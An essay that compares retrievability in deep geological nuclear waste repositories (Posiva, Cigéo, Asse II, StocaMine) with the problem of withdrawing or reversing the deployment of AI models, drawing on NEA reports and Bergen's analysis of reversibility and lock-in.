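# Retrievable nuclear waste repositories as a model for reversible AI deployment

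## Buried waste, deployed models and the question of taking them back

A deep geological repository is a network of tunnels and vaults, several hundred metres down in stable rock, where a country plans to leave its most dangerous radioactive waste permanently. Some countries also want to be able to recover the waste for decades, until they seal the shafts. Companies that develop artificial intelligence face a similar choice about whether to release a powerful model in a way that lets them take it back, and they usually have to decide before anyone knows how the model will behave in wide use. Repository planners have debated whether waste should be retrievable since the late 1970s, so it is worth asking whether any of what they learned applies to AI.

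### High-level waste and the plan to bury it

Some countries treat spent fuel from nuclear reactors as waste. Others reprocess it to extract uranium and plutonium for reuse, which leaves an intensely radioactive liquid that they solidify, often in glass. Both the spent fuel treated as waste and the solidified liquid are high-level waste, the highest of the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) six classes of radioactive waste. High-level waste takes up little volume. According to IAEA figures summarised by NEI Magazine, the low and very low classes make up more than 92% of the world's solid radioactive waste, but the intermediate and high-level classes contain about 95% of the radioactivity. By the same figures, roughly 301,000 tonnes of spent fuel are in storage, and some 7,000 tonnes are added each year.

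In Belgium's classification, which the IAEA has published, "long-lived" low and intermediate-level waste contains slowly decaying atoms that can endanger people for tens of thousands of years, and in some cases hundreds of thousands. High-level waste has its own category above that, partly because it gives off much more heat.

A surface building can hold such material safely as long as people guard it, repair it and replace the containers. This is active control, and nobody can promise it for a hundred thousand years. Burial replaces it with passive safety, in which rock, seals and packaging contain the waste without supervision. Another argument for burial is that, in fairness, the generations who used the electricity should deal with the waste rather than pass on the job. Most national programmes have chosen burial, and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) describes a "strong, international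 scientific consensus" behind it in *Final disposal of radioactive waste* (2020).

In October 2026, Finland's government gave the waste company Posiva the world's first operating licence for a spent-fuel repository (World Nuclear News, *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository*, 2026). Posiva will seal the fuel in iron-and-copper canisters at the surface and place them in tunnels 400 to 450 metres down (Xinhua, *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository*, 2026). It plans for about 3,300 canisters and at most 60 a year, so the work would take about 55 years even at full speed. Posiva expects to continue until the 2120s, then backfill the tunnels and close the site, at which point the Finnish state will take over responsibility for the fuel.

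The pace of the licensing matters as much as the engineering. Posiva applied for its licence at the end of 2021. The ministry wanted the safety regulator's opinion by the end of 2023, extended the deadline in stages, and got a favourable assessment in August 2026. World Nuclear News reported that Posiva still may not start until the regulator has inspected the finished plant, and that it must give the regulator a new safety assessment within ten years. The inspection is a hold point, a planned stage at which a project may not continue until a named body has reviewed it against criteria set beforehand.

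Other programmes follow much the same order, which NEA's *Reversibility and Retrievability (R&R) for the Deep Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Waste* (2011) divides into three phases. Before operation, the builders choose and study a site, design the repository, obtain licences and start digging. During operation, they emplace the waste (put the packages in their final positions) and may then leave the repository open for observation before filling and sealing it. After operation, people may continue to monitor the site from the surface, but eventually it may be forgotten. A single repository can be in several of these stages at once, with a crew digging one gallery while another already holds waste.

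### Four words from the repository planners

The NEA report came out of a four-year project with participants from 15 countries. Much of the effort went into vocabulary, because people from different programmes kept using the same words for different things. Four of the report's terms recur in discussions of the subject.

Reversibility is "the ability in principle to change or reverse decisions" as a disposal system proceeds step by step. It is a property of how people run a project. The NEA working group added that going back should be possible "without disproportionate effort", so a decision can be reversible even if reversing it takes considerable effort.

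Retrievability is narrower and more physical. It means "the ability in principle to recover waste or entire waste packages" after emplacement, while retrieval is the act of getting the waste out. The working group warned specifically against confusing retrievability with retrieval, since a programme can maintain retrievability for a century without retrieving any waste.

The working group defined a repository's closure as the point "when the last access shaft is sealed" so that it could compare programmes. Some countries date closure later, to the end of surveillance.

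The same report explains why a retrievable repository is an odd idea. Disposal, as the NEA uses the word, means putting waste somewhere with no intention of getting it back. If a country plans to retrieve the waste, it should call the facility storage. Retrieval from a repository is therefore a contingency, like evacuating a building, which the architect provides for but hopes nobody will need. Retrieval also gets harder with time. It may be little more than emplacement in reverse before the crew fills a tunnel, but after closure it requires mining.

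### What a developer releases

Each AI model discussed here is stored as a file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts billions of these weights until the model does well at its task. The weights normally stay fixed after that, and running the model means using them to compute an output from an input. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

"Frontier AI" is a loose name for the most capable general models. Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, uses a stricter definition from Markus Anderljung and colleagues, which covers highly capable foundation models (broadly trained models that people can adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. The word "could" matters because a developer may test a model for months and still learn something important only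 after millions of people have started using it. Repository planners have the same worry. The NEA working group's list of reasons for retrievability starts with a safety problem that people recognise only after the waste is in place.

Developers release models in two main ways. With a hosted model, the weights stay on machines that belong to the developer or its cloud partners, and users send questions over a network and receive only the answers, as with ChatGPT. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1 in January 2025.

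Withdrawal means ending access to a deployed model, temporarily or permanently. This is technically simple for a hosted model because the developer can stop answering requests. The developer of an open-weight model can take down its own copy of the file, but every other copy still works.

### Stopping and undoing

Suppose a hospital has spent a year drafting its letters to patients with a hosted model, and the developer switches the model off tonight. The model will produce no new letters, but patients will still have the old ones, including any that give the wrong dose. The deployment is reversible in the sense that the developer can stop it, but not in the sense that stopping it undoes its effects. Many discussions of "reversible" technology confuse these two senses.

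The philosopher Jan Peter Bergen has examined whether geological disposal counts as a reversible technology. He starts from Ibo van de Poel's proposal to treat nuclear energy as a social experiment, in which society learns about the risks while the technology is already in use. Society may learn that the experiment has to end, so Bergen sets two conditions that a reversible technology must meet. Society must be able to stop "the further development and deployment" of the technology, and it must be able to "undo the undesirable outcomes" of having developed and deployed it when it wants to.

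Bergen judges whether geological disposal can be stopped by asking whether an authorised body could reasonably switch to another solution if it ran into trouble, and looks for the answer in American history between 1944 and 1987. A scientific committee recommended burial in 1957. The Atomic Energy Commission committed itself to burial early, and until the 1970s saw little need to study alternatives such as burial under the seabed. After President Carter turned against reprocessing in 1977, there was more spent fuel to dispose of and more pressure to do it quickly. Congress wrote burial into law in 1982. The government later abandoned its chosen site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but burial remained the plan.

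Bergen calls this condition lock-in. It builds up from many small commitments that are each hard to undo, such as a law, a test site or an accepted way of assessing risk. American institutions became locked in even though the technology barely existed and no civil repository was operating.

One objection to the lock-in argument is that the United States may have stuck with burial because burial is the best option. Bergen concedes that nobody can prove what the country would have done if it had a better alternative, and argues that alternatives are missing partly because decades of commitment to burial deprived them of money and attention. That seems right, but it doesn't show how much of the persistence came from history and how much from burial's merits, and the detailed evidence covers only one country.

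On undoing, Bergen ranks four strategies by how close they come to turning back the clock:

- Remediation removes the source of the problem and lets the surrounding system recover largely by itself.
- Reconstruction removes the source too, but people then have to rebuild what the technology damaged.
- Containment leaves the source where it is and shields people from it.
- Compensation pays the victims when even containment fails.

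Geological disposal works almost entirely by containment. The waste stays behind its barriers, and retrieving it would move the hazard without getting rid of it. Bergen points to a possible alternative, partitioning and transmutation, which separates out the longest-lived material and converts it into shorter-lived material. In theory this could cut the dangerous lifetime to as little as 500 to 1,000 years. But by the time it works at scale, many repositories may already be closed, and waste already set in glass is hard to process again.

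Bergen concludes that geological disposal is "practically irreversible", while the NEA working group had called it "in principle always a reversible technology". The two claims mostly don't conflict, because they apply different standards. The working group meant that people could dig the waste up, even long after closure, given enough determination and money. Bergen asks whether a society could both change course and be rid of the harm. Many technologies fail that test, including coal-fired power stations, so the verdict on burial is less informative than it sounds. Bergen's two conditions are more useful than the verdict, because they separate the question of changing course from the question of removing the harm, and the single word "reversible" can hide that difference.

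Bergen also notes that the two abilities can conflict. Transmutation would make the waste easier to undo, but it needs so many industrial facilities and institutions that a country might become locked into transmutation instead.

None of this is about AI. Bergen suggests that the advice on avoiding lock-in is general enough to apply to other technologies, but that the strategies for undoing harm may need rethinking for each one. Applying either condition to AI models is an inference, though the hospital example suggests it is a natural one, because a developer can be fully able to stop a model yet unable to undo most of what it has already done.

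### Nuclear precedents without the waste

People who write about AI governance often draw on nuclear history. Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for studies that take lessons for AI from the nuclear domain, and reviewed 43 of them.

Weapons and their control dominate the literature comparing AI with nuclear technology. One group of studies covers the years around the first atomic bomb and the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international body control of dangerous nuclear activities. Another draws on Cold War strategy, and includes a proposal to adapt mutual assured destruction into a threat to disable a rival's AI projects. A large group discusses whether AI needs its own version of the IAEA, or treats advanced chips as the counterpart of uranium, a physical input that governments can count and restrict. The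 most recent group covers domestic safety rules and draws lessons from nuclear power station regulation, accident reporting and liability law.

Hatz's review never mentions waste disposal, and no title in its reference list refers to it. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that no established literature compares retrievable repositories with the release of AI models. Hatz's example search terms include "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "atoms for peace", which a paper about repositories would be unlikely to use, and one of the 43 works may contain a passing remark about waste that the review left out.

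The closest comparison is more general. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) likens AI to nuclear technology because both carry irreversible risks, and its list of "one-way doors" for AI includes autonomous agents whose goals don't match what people want. It also notes that fission takes rare materials and complex infrastructure, while models spread cheaply once their weights are released. Hatz reports that Girish Sastry and colleagues found no direct nuclear parallel for the risk posed by releasing trained weights.

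Critics of nuclear analogies emphasise such differences, noting that AI is software, that private companies build it, and that it changes quickly. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without a close match, because it can supply concepts and because finding out exactly why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is instructive. That defence suits the waste comparison rather well. Most of the precedents in the review concern who may have a dangerous technology and how others can check. Repository planners instead have to put something in place while still unsure about it, and decide how reversible to keep it, for how long, and who pays.

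According to the NEA working group, national programmes generally agree that a closed repository must be safe without relying on retrieval, and that the ability to retrieve waste does not justify going ahead when the builders have not convincingly shown passive safety. AI developers may find this constraint uncomfortable, because a developer who releases a model on the grounds that they can always switch it off is relying on active control, with no passive safeguard comparable to a sealed shaft. Which parts of repository practice carry over to the release of AI models, and under what conditions?

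## How repository programmes keep retrieval possible

Crews fill, backfill and seal a repository piece by piece over decades. Each step makes the waste harder to reach but leaves people with less to look after. The NEA working group described this trade-off with a six-stage retrievability scale, which planners have tested at meetings with interested groups in France and Scotland.

### The retrievability scale

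| Where the waste is | How people would get it out | Passive safety | Active control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. In storage | Remove it, as the store's design allows | Solid waste form and storage container | Staff run and guard the store |
| 2. In an open disposal cell | Reverse the emplacement steps | Adds a disposal container, an engineered cell and hundreds of metres of rock | Staff manage, monitor and guard the cells |
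| 3. In a sealed cell | Prepare the site underground, then open the cell | Adds backfill or a seal in the cell | Staff maintain the tunnels up to the seals and may monitor the cells |
| 4. In a sealed zone | Dig out the galleries again | Adds backfill or seals in the galleries | Guards, records and international inspections |
| 5. In a closed repository | Dig new accesses from the surface and build plants to receive the waste | Adds sealed shafts | Records and remote checks, for as long as society keeps them up |
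| 6. In the distant future | Mine it, because the packages have decayed | Rock and remaining barriers, with much less radioactivity to contain | Site markers and archives |

Staff can take a package out of an interim store whenever they need to. Apart from the solid form of the waste and the strength of its container, safety depends entirely on the people who run and guard the building.

After a package is moved into an underground cell (the vault or borehole that will hold it), a crew can usually still retrieve it by reversing the emplacement procedure, as long as the cell stays open. The rock overhead now gives protection, but staff still have to ventilate the tunnels, monitor the cells and keep intruders out. Each retrieval also requires handling a dangerous package again underground, where the power can fail or the roof can collapse.

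Backfill in the cell supports the surrounding rock, and a seal slows the movement of water. To retrieve a package after the cell is backfilled, a crew has to remove the fill, possibly with ageing equipment and in a cell that the rock has begun to squeeze. Once the galleries leading to the cells are filled, the crew has to dig those out too. The sealed zone needs no maintenance at that stage, although people may still monitor it from a distance.

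Retrieval after closure requires mining, which would need a new licence, new access from the surface, and new plants to process and store the recovered waste. In the last stage the containers fail, but the waste is still nearby. The Swiss disposal company Nagra expects complete containment for at least 10,000 years at its proposed site, and expects most of the radioactive material to stay close to where it was placed even after that. The NEA working group compares the effort of recovery at this stage to that of saving the temples of Abu Simbel.

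The possibility of retrieval never quite disappears, because a working repository keeps the waste in one small place, where people can dig it up. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote its disposal rules in the 1980s, it also linked retrieval to containment, reasoning that if waste is still retrievable, it has not dispersed.

The type of rock affects how much effort retrieval takes at every stage. Tunnels in hard crystalline rock largely support themselves. Tunnels in clay, as in France and Switzerland, may need bolts, steel or concrete linings to stay open for long. Salt flows and tends to close around the containers, especially if they are hot.

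The scale ranks the stages but does not give their costs. On cost, the working group says only that retrieval would probably cost at least as much as the original disposal, and that the public would ultimately pay through electricity bills or taxes.

### What retrieval may not excuse

The NEA working group reported that national programmes generally agree on several conditions that rule out relying on waste always being retrievable to some degree.

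Since disposal implies no intention to retrieve, the owner must first decide that the material is waste and not a future fuel. In public debate, people can easily confuse disposal with storage. The French legal term for disposal, *stockage*, means temporary storage in everyday French.

A regulator must also license the closed repository as if nobody would ever go back in. Some countries require retrievability before closure for operational safety, because a crew that finds a damaged package must be able to remove it safely. None of the programmes in the survey requires retrievability after closure as a basic safety feature.

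The working group fixes hold-point criteria in advance partly to maintain trust, since a reversal that an authority orders on the spot can look arbitrary. Another reason is that a licensing decision is only a decision if the regulator could refuse. In March 2010 the US Department of Energy tried to withdraw its application for a repository at Yucca Mountain. The licensing board refused, ruling that once the regulator had accepted the application for review, the 1982 law required a formal decision on the merits. The law contained no procedure for the department to change course at that stage.

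The number of hold points is a matter of judgement. Small steps are easier for a community to accept and make unpleasant surprises less likely, but they lengthen the project, raise its cost and can add risks during the wait. Each recorded decision to continue also makes the next one easier, including the decision to close. The working group acknowledges this, describing reversibility as "a way to close down options in a considered manner". A sceptic could argue that these recorded decisions merely document lock-in. The working group also found that many programmes had not yet worked out their stepwise procedures in detail, even where a stepwise approach was national policy. It did not think this was necessarily a fault, because a procedure written decades early may not fit when the time comes, but criteria cannot constrain decisions until someone writes them.

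Finally, retrievability must not endanger long-term safety. Some provisions, such as containers that resist corrosion for longer, improve safety and also make the waste easier to retrieve. Others, such as leaving galleries open, keep the waste within reach but delay the backfill and seals that the long-term safety case depends on, and the barriers already in place may deteriorate in the meantime. This is why the working group wants regulators to take part early in any decision to delay closure.

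### Cigéo

France has written these ideas into law in unusual detail. Andra, the national radioactive waste agency, wants to build a repository called Cigéo about 500 metres down in clay, near the village of Bure in eastern France. It would hold 83,000 cubic metres of high-level and long-lived intermediate-level waste. These two classes make up 3% of French radioactive waste by volume and contain 99% of its radioactivity, according to Amblard and Salmon (2026) in *L'évaluation de la demande d'autorisation de création (DAC) de Cigéo*. Maxime Amblard, a deputy, and Daniel Salmon, a senator, assessed Andra's application on behalf of the parliamentary office that evaluates scientific and technological choices. Amblard has a contract with the nuclear company Framatome, which is suspended during Amblard's time in parliament.

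In 2006 parliament required the site to stay reversible for at least 100 years. In 2016 it defined reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue building and operating the repository section by section, or to reassess earlier choices and change how the country manages the waste. That year it also allowed the government to authorise the repository by decree, which previously required a new law first. Parliament does not have to legislate again until after a pilot phase.

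Under the 2016 law, reversibility has four components.

**Gradual construction** means that Andra digs the site in stages. ASNR's *Avis n° 2025-AV-016* (2025), the nuclear safety regulator's formal opinion on the application, gives the current dates. Earthworks would begin in 2028, and tunnelling down from the surface in about 2035. Crews would dig the first cells for intermediate-level waste in about 2040 and for high-level waste in about 2045. The first radioactive packages would go underground in about 2050. Andra has promised further evidence before most of these dates. For instance, before it digs the first cells, it has to set a maximum gas pressure for the repository, comfortably below the pressure that would fracture the clay. ASNR says it may turn some of these promises into hold points.

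**Adaptability** concerns changes in what France counts as waste. France now treats spent fuel awaiting reprocessing, about 11,200 tonnes, as reusable material. If a future government gave up reprocessing, the country would have much more waste to bury. Andra therefore has to show that it could modify Cigéo to take spent fuel, as well as waste from six planned reactors. ASNR has so far found nothing that would rule this out, but it wants much stronger proof that buried spent fuel could never start a chain reaction. Any increase in the site's maximum capacity would need a new authorisation.

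**Flexible operation** concerns the day-to-day running of the repository. The operator should be able to handle late deliveries, adopt better machines, and close a section earlier or later than planned. ASNR has asked Andra to turn this principle into equipment and working arrangements, which suggests that much of it has not yet been worked out in practice.

**Recoverable packages** are what most people think of when they hear "reversible", and they are the hardest of the four components to engineer. Machines will slide the high-level waste into horizontal tubes more than 100 metres long. The clay squeezes these tubes, which must keep their shape for over a century if a robot is to pull the packages back out. The packages will also rust, though Amblard and Salmon heard on a visit to the underground laboratory at Bure that robots could clean them before removing them.

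ASNR is more concerned about corrosion. Andra's first recipe for the cement that fills the gap between tube and rock caused the metal to corrode at a significant rate, and work on other recipes has not got far. Corrosion also produces hydrogen, as does radiation acting on some of the intermediate-level waste, so a crew might have to retrieve packages from a cell with an explosive atmosphere. ASNR wants Andra to complete its case on explosions before tunnelling starts. It considers Andra's latest retrieval scenarios better than earlier ones, and Andra will test its retrieval arrangements during the pilot phase. Cigéo is designed to allow high-level waste to be recovered, but nobody has yet demonstrated this there.

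The requirement to keep packages recoverable also has a time limit. Parliament required this only for a period "consistent with" the plan for operating and closing the site. In 2017, the state's former technical institute for nuclear safety interpreted that as the operating period, which lasts about a century and ends when the site closes.

#### Reviews, the pilot phase and two more laws

Andra has to review the reversibility of the site at least every five years. It asked a working group from Anccli, the national association of the local information committees that follow nuclear sites on behalf of residents, what these reviews should contain. The group's report, *Les revues de réversibilité* (2025), recommends that each review state which choices can no longer be reversed and which are still open, both physically and as a matter of decision. The group also wants a simple gauge for each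 of the four components, with criteria fixed beforehand so that readers can compare reviews. It would like the first review, in about 2028, to show how the cost of recovering a package depends on its position, and to explain what would happen to a package that Cigéo could not take back. These requests are not binding, but a public list of what has become irreversible would be harder to dispute than a general assurance of reversibility.

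As Andra proposes it, the pilot phase would start as soon as the government signs the decree. It would cover construction, trials with non-radioactive packages, and then about five years of emplacing real waste. Amblard and Salmon put the first high-level waste at 2080, although Andra's pilot plan already includes three types that give off little heat. At the end of the phase, in about 2060, the law sets out a sequence:

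1. Andra reports on the results.
2. ASNR and a national commission of scientific experts each give an opinion on the report.
3. The parliamentary office evaluates the results and reports to committees of both houses.
4. The government presents a bill that adjusts the conditions for reversibility.
5. ASNR may then license full operation, but not if the site fails to guarantee reversibility as the law defines it.

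Final closure, in about 2150, would take yet another law. No agency or minister could seal the site alone.

#### Where the project stands

Andra applied for authorisation in January 2023. In November 2025 ASNR concluded that the safety case was mature enough for this stage and that the gaps it had found need not prevent a decree. It asked for more work on fire, explosions, seal performance and waste set in bitumen, which can burn. The bitumen packages make up 18% of the planned total, and Andra will keep them out of the pilot phase.

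The parliamentary office published its report on 18 June 2026. Amblard and Salmon want the decree to single out five problems that Andra must solve before the site opens, including corrosion in the high-level cells and fire in the bitumen packages. They also suggest that the office carry out an extra evaluation in about 2040, before any waste goes underground, of how reversibility would work in practice. This would fill a gap, because the next milestone that the law provides for after the decree is the opening of the site in 2050, and Andra will have built the first part of it by then.

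A public inquiry ran from 18 May to 16 July 2026. Local people had expected it in the autumn, and France's official committee for nuclear transparency regretted that the government had brought it forward without consulting anyone. The committee had also asked for a national inquiry, but the government held a local one. Because of the new timetable, the parliamentary report came out halfway through the inquiry, too late to inform much of the debate. When they wrote, Amblard and Salmon thought the authorisation could come in 2027.

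### Other countries' rules

No two national programmes treat retrieval in the same way, according to the NEA survey, which gives the rules as they stood in 2011.

In the United States, Congress required that waste at Yucca Mountain stay retrievable until closure. It left the Department of Energy to propose the length of the retrieval period, and the nuclear regulator had to approve it as part of the construction permit. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in New Mexico, takes long-lived waste that is less radioactive. There the department must retrieve waste on demand, as far as practicable, and had to show that removal was feasible with existing technology. The EPA accepted that removal might involve "substantial cost and occupational risk".

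Swiss law requires a long period of monitoring before a repository is closed, and requires that the waste remain retrievable "without great effort" until then. The idea comes from an expert group that, in its 2000 report, ranked safety above freedom of choice and preferred monitored disposal only if detailed studies showed that it could be about as safe as ordinary disposal.

Germany required waste to be retrievable during a repository's operating phase. Ten years earlier, its government had stopped work on the Gorleben site, partly to wait for progress on retrieval. A later European study confirmed that crews could recover canisters from boreholes in salt.

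Finland and Sweden plan to use the same basic design, with copper-clad canisters in hard rock. Finland required retrievability but considered that the design provided it without special measures. (The NEA's report describes the requirement in one place as part of the law and in another as a condition of the government's decision in principle.) Sweden had no such requirement, but its waste company built retrievability into the design anyway and practised recovering canisters in an underground laboratory. So whether a country legally requires waste to be retrievable is a poor guide to how much work it has done on retrieval.

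### Whether waste should be retrievable

#### The case for

Andra describes its attitude as one of "modesty and humility", because engineers may have missed something and science will advance. More generally, the US National Academy of Sciences advised Congress in 1969 that, other things being equal, reversibility should count as a major benefit of a technology and irreversibility as a major drawback. Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for what a flexible choice gains from later learning.

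Another argument is fairness to later generations, who will live with the site and may judge it by different standards or want what is in it. A 1983 Swedish study considered that people might one day dig up the spent fuel, or even the copper around it, and concluded that the present generation owed them good records so they would know what they were doing.

Public consent is another reason to keep waste retrievable. A Canadian review panel found in 1998 that the country's repository plan lacked enough public support, partly because many people wanted more room for monitoring and retrieval. The NEA working group came to think that people who make such demands care less about getting the waste out than about keeping a say in what happens. It also suggested that retrievability reduces the risk that a country never builds a repository and leaves its waste in surface stores indefinitely.

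That may well be true, but it is an argument for getting repositories built, and many of the working group's members build or plan them. It is little evidence of whether retrievability will make anyone safer. The working group recognised this danger and advised against research on retrieval whose only purpose is to win acceptance.

#### The case against

Retrieval exposes workers to radiation. For this reason, Jean-Paul Minon, a member of the expert commission that advises on Cigéo, told the French parliamentary office that any decision to retrieve needs a justification. The NEA working group points out that even if a repository were performing worse than planned, removing the waste might put workers at greater risk than leaving it in place.

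Retrievability can also prolong the operating phase, the most dangerous part of the project, when safety depends on people. The specialists whom Amblard and Salmon consulted worried more about this phase, when people, machines, ventilation and waste share the same tunnels, than about the next hundred thousand years. How much time retrievability adds depends on the country. Cigéo would need to operate for about a century in any case, since much of its waste does not exist yet and the hottest packages need decades to cool. The objection is stronger where a country is otherwise ready to seal the site and leaves it open only to keep retrieval easy.

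A site that stays open might never close, because war or economic collapse could lead people to abandon it with the shafts unsealed. That would be worse than closing it early. Participants in the technical discussions on Cigéo raised this risk, and Andra has agreed to study it. ASNR expects the study to consider whether a crew could close the site early if trouble seemed likely.

Waste that is easy to retrieve is also easier to steal or use for weapons. Spent fuel contains plutonium, and international inspectors have to monitor it until it is "practicably irretrievable", so retrievability conflicts with arms control. This matters most in countries that bury spent fuel whole, such as Finland, and less for the high-level waste at Cigéo, because reprocessing has already removed most of the plutonium.

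Much of this stems from a conflict between two principles that nearly everyone in the field accepts: the generations who produced the waste should not leave their descendants a burden, and they should leave them a choice. Keeping that choice open is itself something of a burden, because someone has to keep the records, pay the guards and, at the very least, meet to decide. The NEA working group did not claim to resolve this conflict, and expected the balance to differ between countries and over time. It advised that each country should at least have a position.

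#### Is Cigéo's reversibility real?

Critics in France say the country has reversibility in name only. During the Senate debate in 2016, Ronan Dantec, who opposed the bill, warned that it might offer only *une définition fumeuse*, a woolly definition. The critics have some grounds for suspicion, because StocaMine, an underground toxic waste dump in Alsace, was also supposed to be reversible, and that promise failed.

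They can also argue from the wording of the law, which defines reversibility as the ability either to continue or to reconsider, so a project that simply continues for a hundred years satisfies it. Andra says in a brochure that recoverability is not a goal in itself, and that anyone who wants to retrieve packages must show an advantage over leaving them in place. Amblard and Salmon think this is probably right on safety grounds, but admit that some people will find it contrary to the spirit of the law.

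After participants in a 2013 public debate complained that recoverability was vague, Andra defined it as the ability to remove packages from the repository. In 2016 it submitted a 108-page file of technical options for the regulator to examine. It has designed the packages so that machines can grip them, and it has committed to retrieval tests. The law gives parliament a say before full operation and again before closure, and ASNR cannot license a site that fails to guarantee reversibility.

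This answers the charge that nobody has thought about how to get the packages out. It is less convincing on whether anyone could really choose to do so. In Bergen's terms, a society can stop a technology only if it could reasonably switch to something else, and France has spent thirty years ruling out the alternatives. In March 2026 an official committee found no realistic substitute for deep disposal and advised against waiting for one. If the committee is right, France could "reassess" but would have little to switch to. The money already spent will also affect the decision. The government puts the full cost of Cigéo at €37 billion, and an executive of the nuclear fuel company Orano told Amblard and Salmon that initial construction alone would take €9.7 billion of it. Parliament will not vote on the results of the pilot phase until that €9.7 billion has been spent.

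Stopping Cigéo will be physically simple until about 2050, because it will hold no waste before then. After that, Anccli's question about what would happen to a retrieved package that Cigéo could not take back is a good test of whether the choice is real. If France has no store ready for retrieved waste, parliament could vote to bring the packages up and have nowhere to put them.

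## What retrieval has required in practice: Asse II and StocaMine

Two old mines give some idea of what it takes to get buried waste back out. At Asse II, in the German state of Lower Saxony, the government is legally required to retrieve radioactive waste but does not yet have a safe way to do it. StocaMine, a toxic waste dump in Alsace that French critics cite as an argument against Cigéo, was originally permitted for reversible storage, but crews are now sealing the waste in permanently.

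### Asse II

Between 1967 and 1978, Asse II's operators put about 126,000 drums of low- and intermediate-level waste into 13 disused mining chambers, most of them 750 metres down. The waste includes filters, scrap metal, paper and rubble, and about 67% of it came from nuclear power stations, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The disposal was legal at the time, but no regulator could license it today, and nobody could show that leaving the waste in place would meet the legal safety objectives.

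Asse II, unlike a modern repository, is a worked-out salt mine full of old chambers, and salt water runs into it. BGE's *Projektleistungsbericht 2017* (2026), a progress report by the federal company that has run the mine since 2017, gives a long-term average inflow of about 12.8 cubic metres a day. Crews have to catch the brine before it reaches the waste, check that it is clean enough to release, and hand it to a disposal firm.

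In 2023 the main collection point for brine began to fail. Within weeks the flow there had dropped sharply and more brine was appearing lower in the mine, where it threatened to enter the chambers. On its way down it picked up mercury from old backfill, and one of BGE's two disposal firms could no longer accept it. BGE found the main stream again in June 2025 and in March 2026 traced it to a crack in the rock.

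Asse II came under nuclear law in 2009. It was already being closed under ordinary mining law, so its buildings, equipment and tunnels had received little investment. The Atomic Energy Act requires the mine to be closed without delay, with the waste retrieved first.

#### Why the old mine will not do

BGE cannot send crews back in by the route the drums took. The tunnels beside the chambers are too badly damaged to cut safe entrances from, and the whole mine is still deteriorating. The existing main shaft is so cramped that mechanics had to take some vehicles apart to get them down it. BGE plans to renovate that shaft, but only to carry people and ordinary materials, not retrieved waste.

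BGE therefore wants to sink a new shaft, Asse 5, and dig a separate retrieval mine from it. Crews need the shaft and its hoist first, to excavate the new tunnels and bring in the retrieval machines. According to BGE's *Construction of Asse 5 shaft pushes back retrieval* (2026), clearing of the site should begin in 2031 and the hoist could be ready in 2039. BGE has given up its plan to start retrieval in 2033 and has not set a new date. It blames difficult geology and delays in buying land for the exploratory drilling. Even if the hoist is ready on time, retrieval will begin more than sixty years after the last drum went in.

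BGE expected to spend about €4.7 billion before retrieval began, including the cost of keeping the mine open and preparing for an emergency. It made that estimate when it still planned to start retrieval in 2033, and the figure excludes retrieval itself, interim storage and final disposal. The German federal government's answer to questions in parliament, *Fortgang, Kostenentwicklung und Verwaltungssteuerung bei der Rückholung der radioaktiven Abfälle* (2026), puts spending on Asse at €154 million in 2022 and €191 million in 2025. The government says it cannot estimate the total until BGE has planned the retrieval in detail.

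The retrieved drums will also need a treatment plant and an interim store. BGE has bought about half the land for these facilities, but a landowners' association in the village of Remlingen has not agreed to sell.

#### Planning to give up

BGE also has to prepare for the brine getting out of control, which a 2009 safety review could not rule out. Since 2017 its crews have pumped about 142,000 cubic metres of special concrete into the mine, three times the volume of the waste. Some of this went into barriers to slow the brine. Crews have finished 50 barriers and plan another 34. In an emergency they would fill selected waste chambers, flood the mine with a prepared solution and seal the shafts.

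BGE has drafted criteria for deciding when the inflow has become uncontrollable. An expert commission was still reviewing the draft in 2026, so Germany had no final criteria for giving up on an orderly closure. The barriers and the concrete must be in place before retrieval starts, so BGE is closing off parts of the old mine while it plans a new way in.

### StocaMine

StocaMine holds non-radioactive waste that contains mercury, arsenic, chromium and cyanide, among other things, and is too dangerous for a surface dump. Workers dug new galleries for it in rock salt, which they reached through the shafts of an old potash mine. In February 1997 the prefect, the state's representative in the département, authorised reversible storage of up to 320,000 tonnes for thirty years.

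French law appears to make reversibility the default for such sites. A permit can only be for a limited period, and the operator must remove the waste when it expires. But the same article allows the prefect to extend the permit indefinitely once deliveries have stopped for at least a year, after an environmental assessment and a review of the alternatives. (The article does not cover radioactive waste, so Cigéo has its own rules.)

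The first waste arrived in 1999. The site held about 44,000 tonnes by September 2002, when storage block 15 caught fire. France's national auditor, the Cour des comptes, reports in *Les Mines de potasse d'Alsace (MDPA) et le devenir du site Stocamine* (2024) that waste prohibited by the permit caused the fire. The site had working checks, but staff did not carry them out properly on that batch because the director personally intervened. The fire and the emergency work poisoned 76 people, and the site took no more waste.

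For the next twelve years the main question was what to do with the waste already there. Experts recommended removing most of the mercury waste and sealing in the rest, and in 2014 the auditors criticised the state for taking so long to decide. Crews removed mercury waste between 2014 and 2017. What followed was mostly litigation over the rest:

- In March 2017 the prefect authorised permanent storage.
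- In October 2021 the appeal court in Nancy annulled that order, as the Cour administrative d'appel de Nancy announced in *Stocamine* (2021).
- In September 2023 the prefect issued a new order for permanent storage, and in November judges in Strasbourg suspended it.
- In February 2024 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, lifted the suspension because it considered the sealing work urgent, according to the environmental group Notre Affaire à Tous (2024).

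In June 2025 the Strasbourg administrative court rejected three challenges to the 2023 order, mainly because the salt is creeping and slowly closing the galleries (Tribunal administratif de Strasbourg, 2025). The French geological survey, BRGM, had concluded in 2018 that removal was possible if work began quickly. It inspected the mine again in February 2023 and found that too little time remained.

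A 2020 study by the engineering firms Antea and Tractebel had also found removal possible in theory. Its plan would have brought the total removed to 99.5% of the mercury and 99.9% of the arsenic, but only 56.9% of the cadmium. It assumed no rock failure, no trouble in handling a very large number of packages, and no other mishap. The court thought these conditions ruled the plan out, and concluded that nobody could now remove the waste with acceptable risks to workers and the environment.

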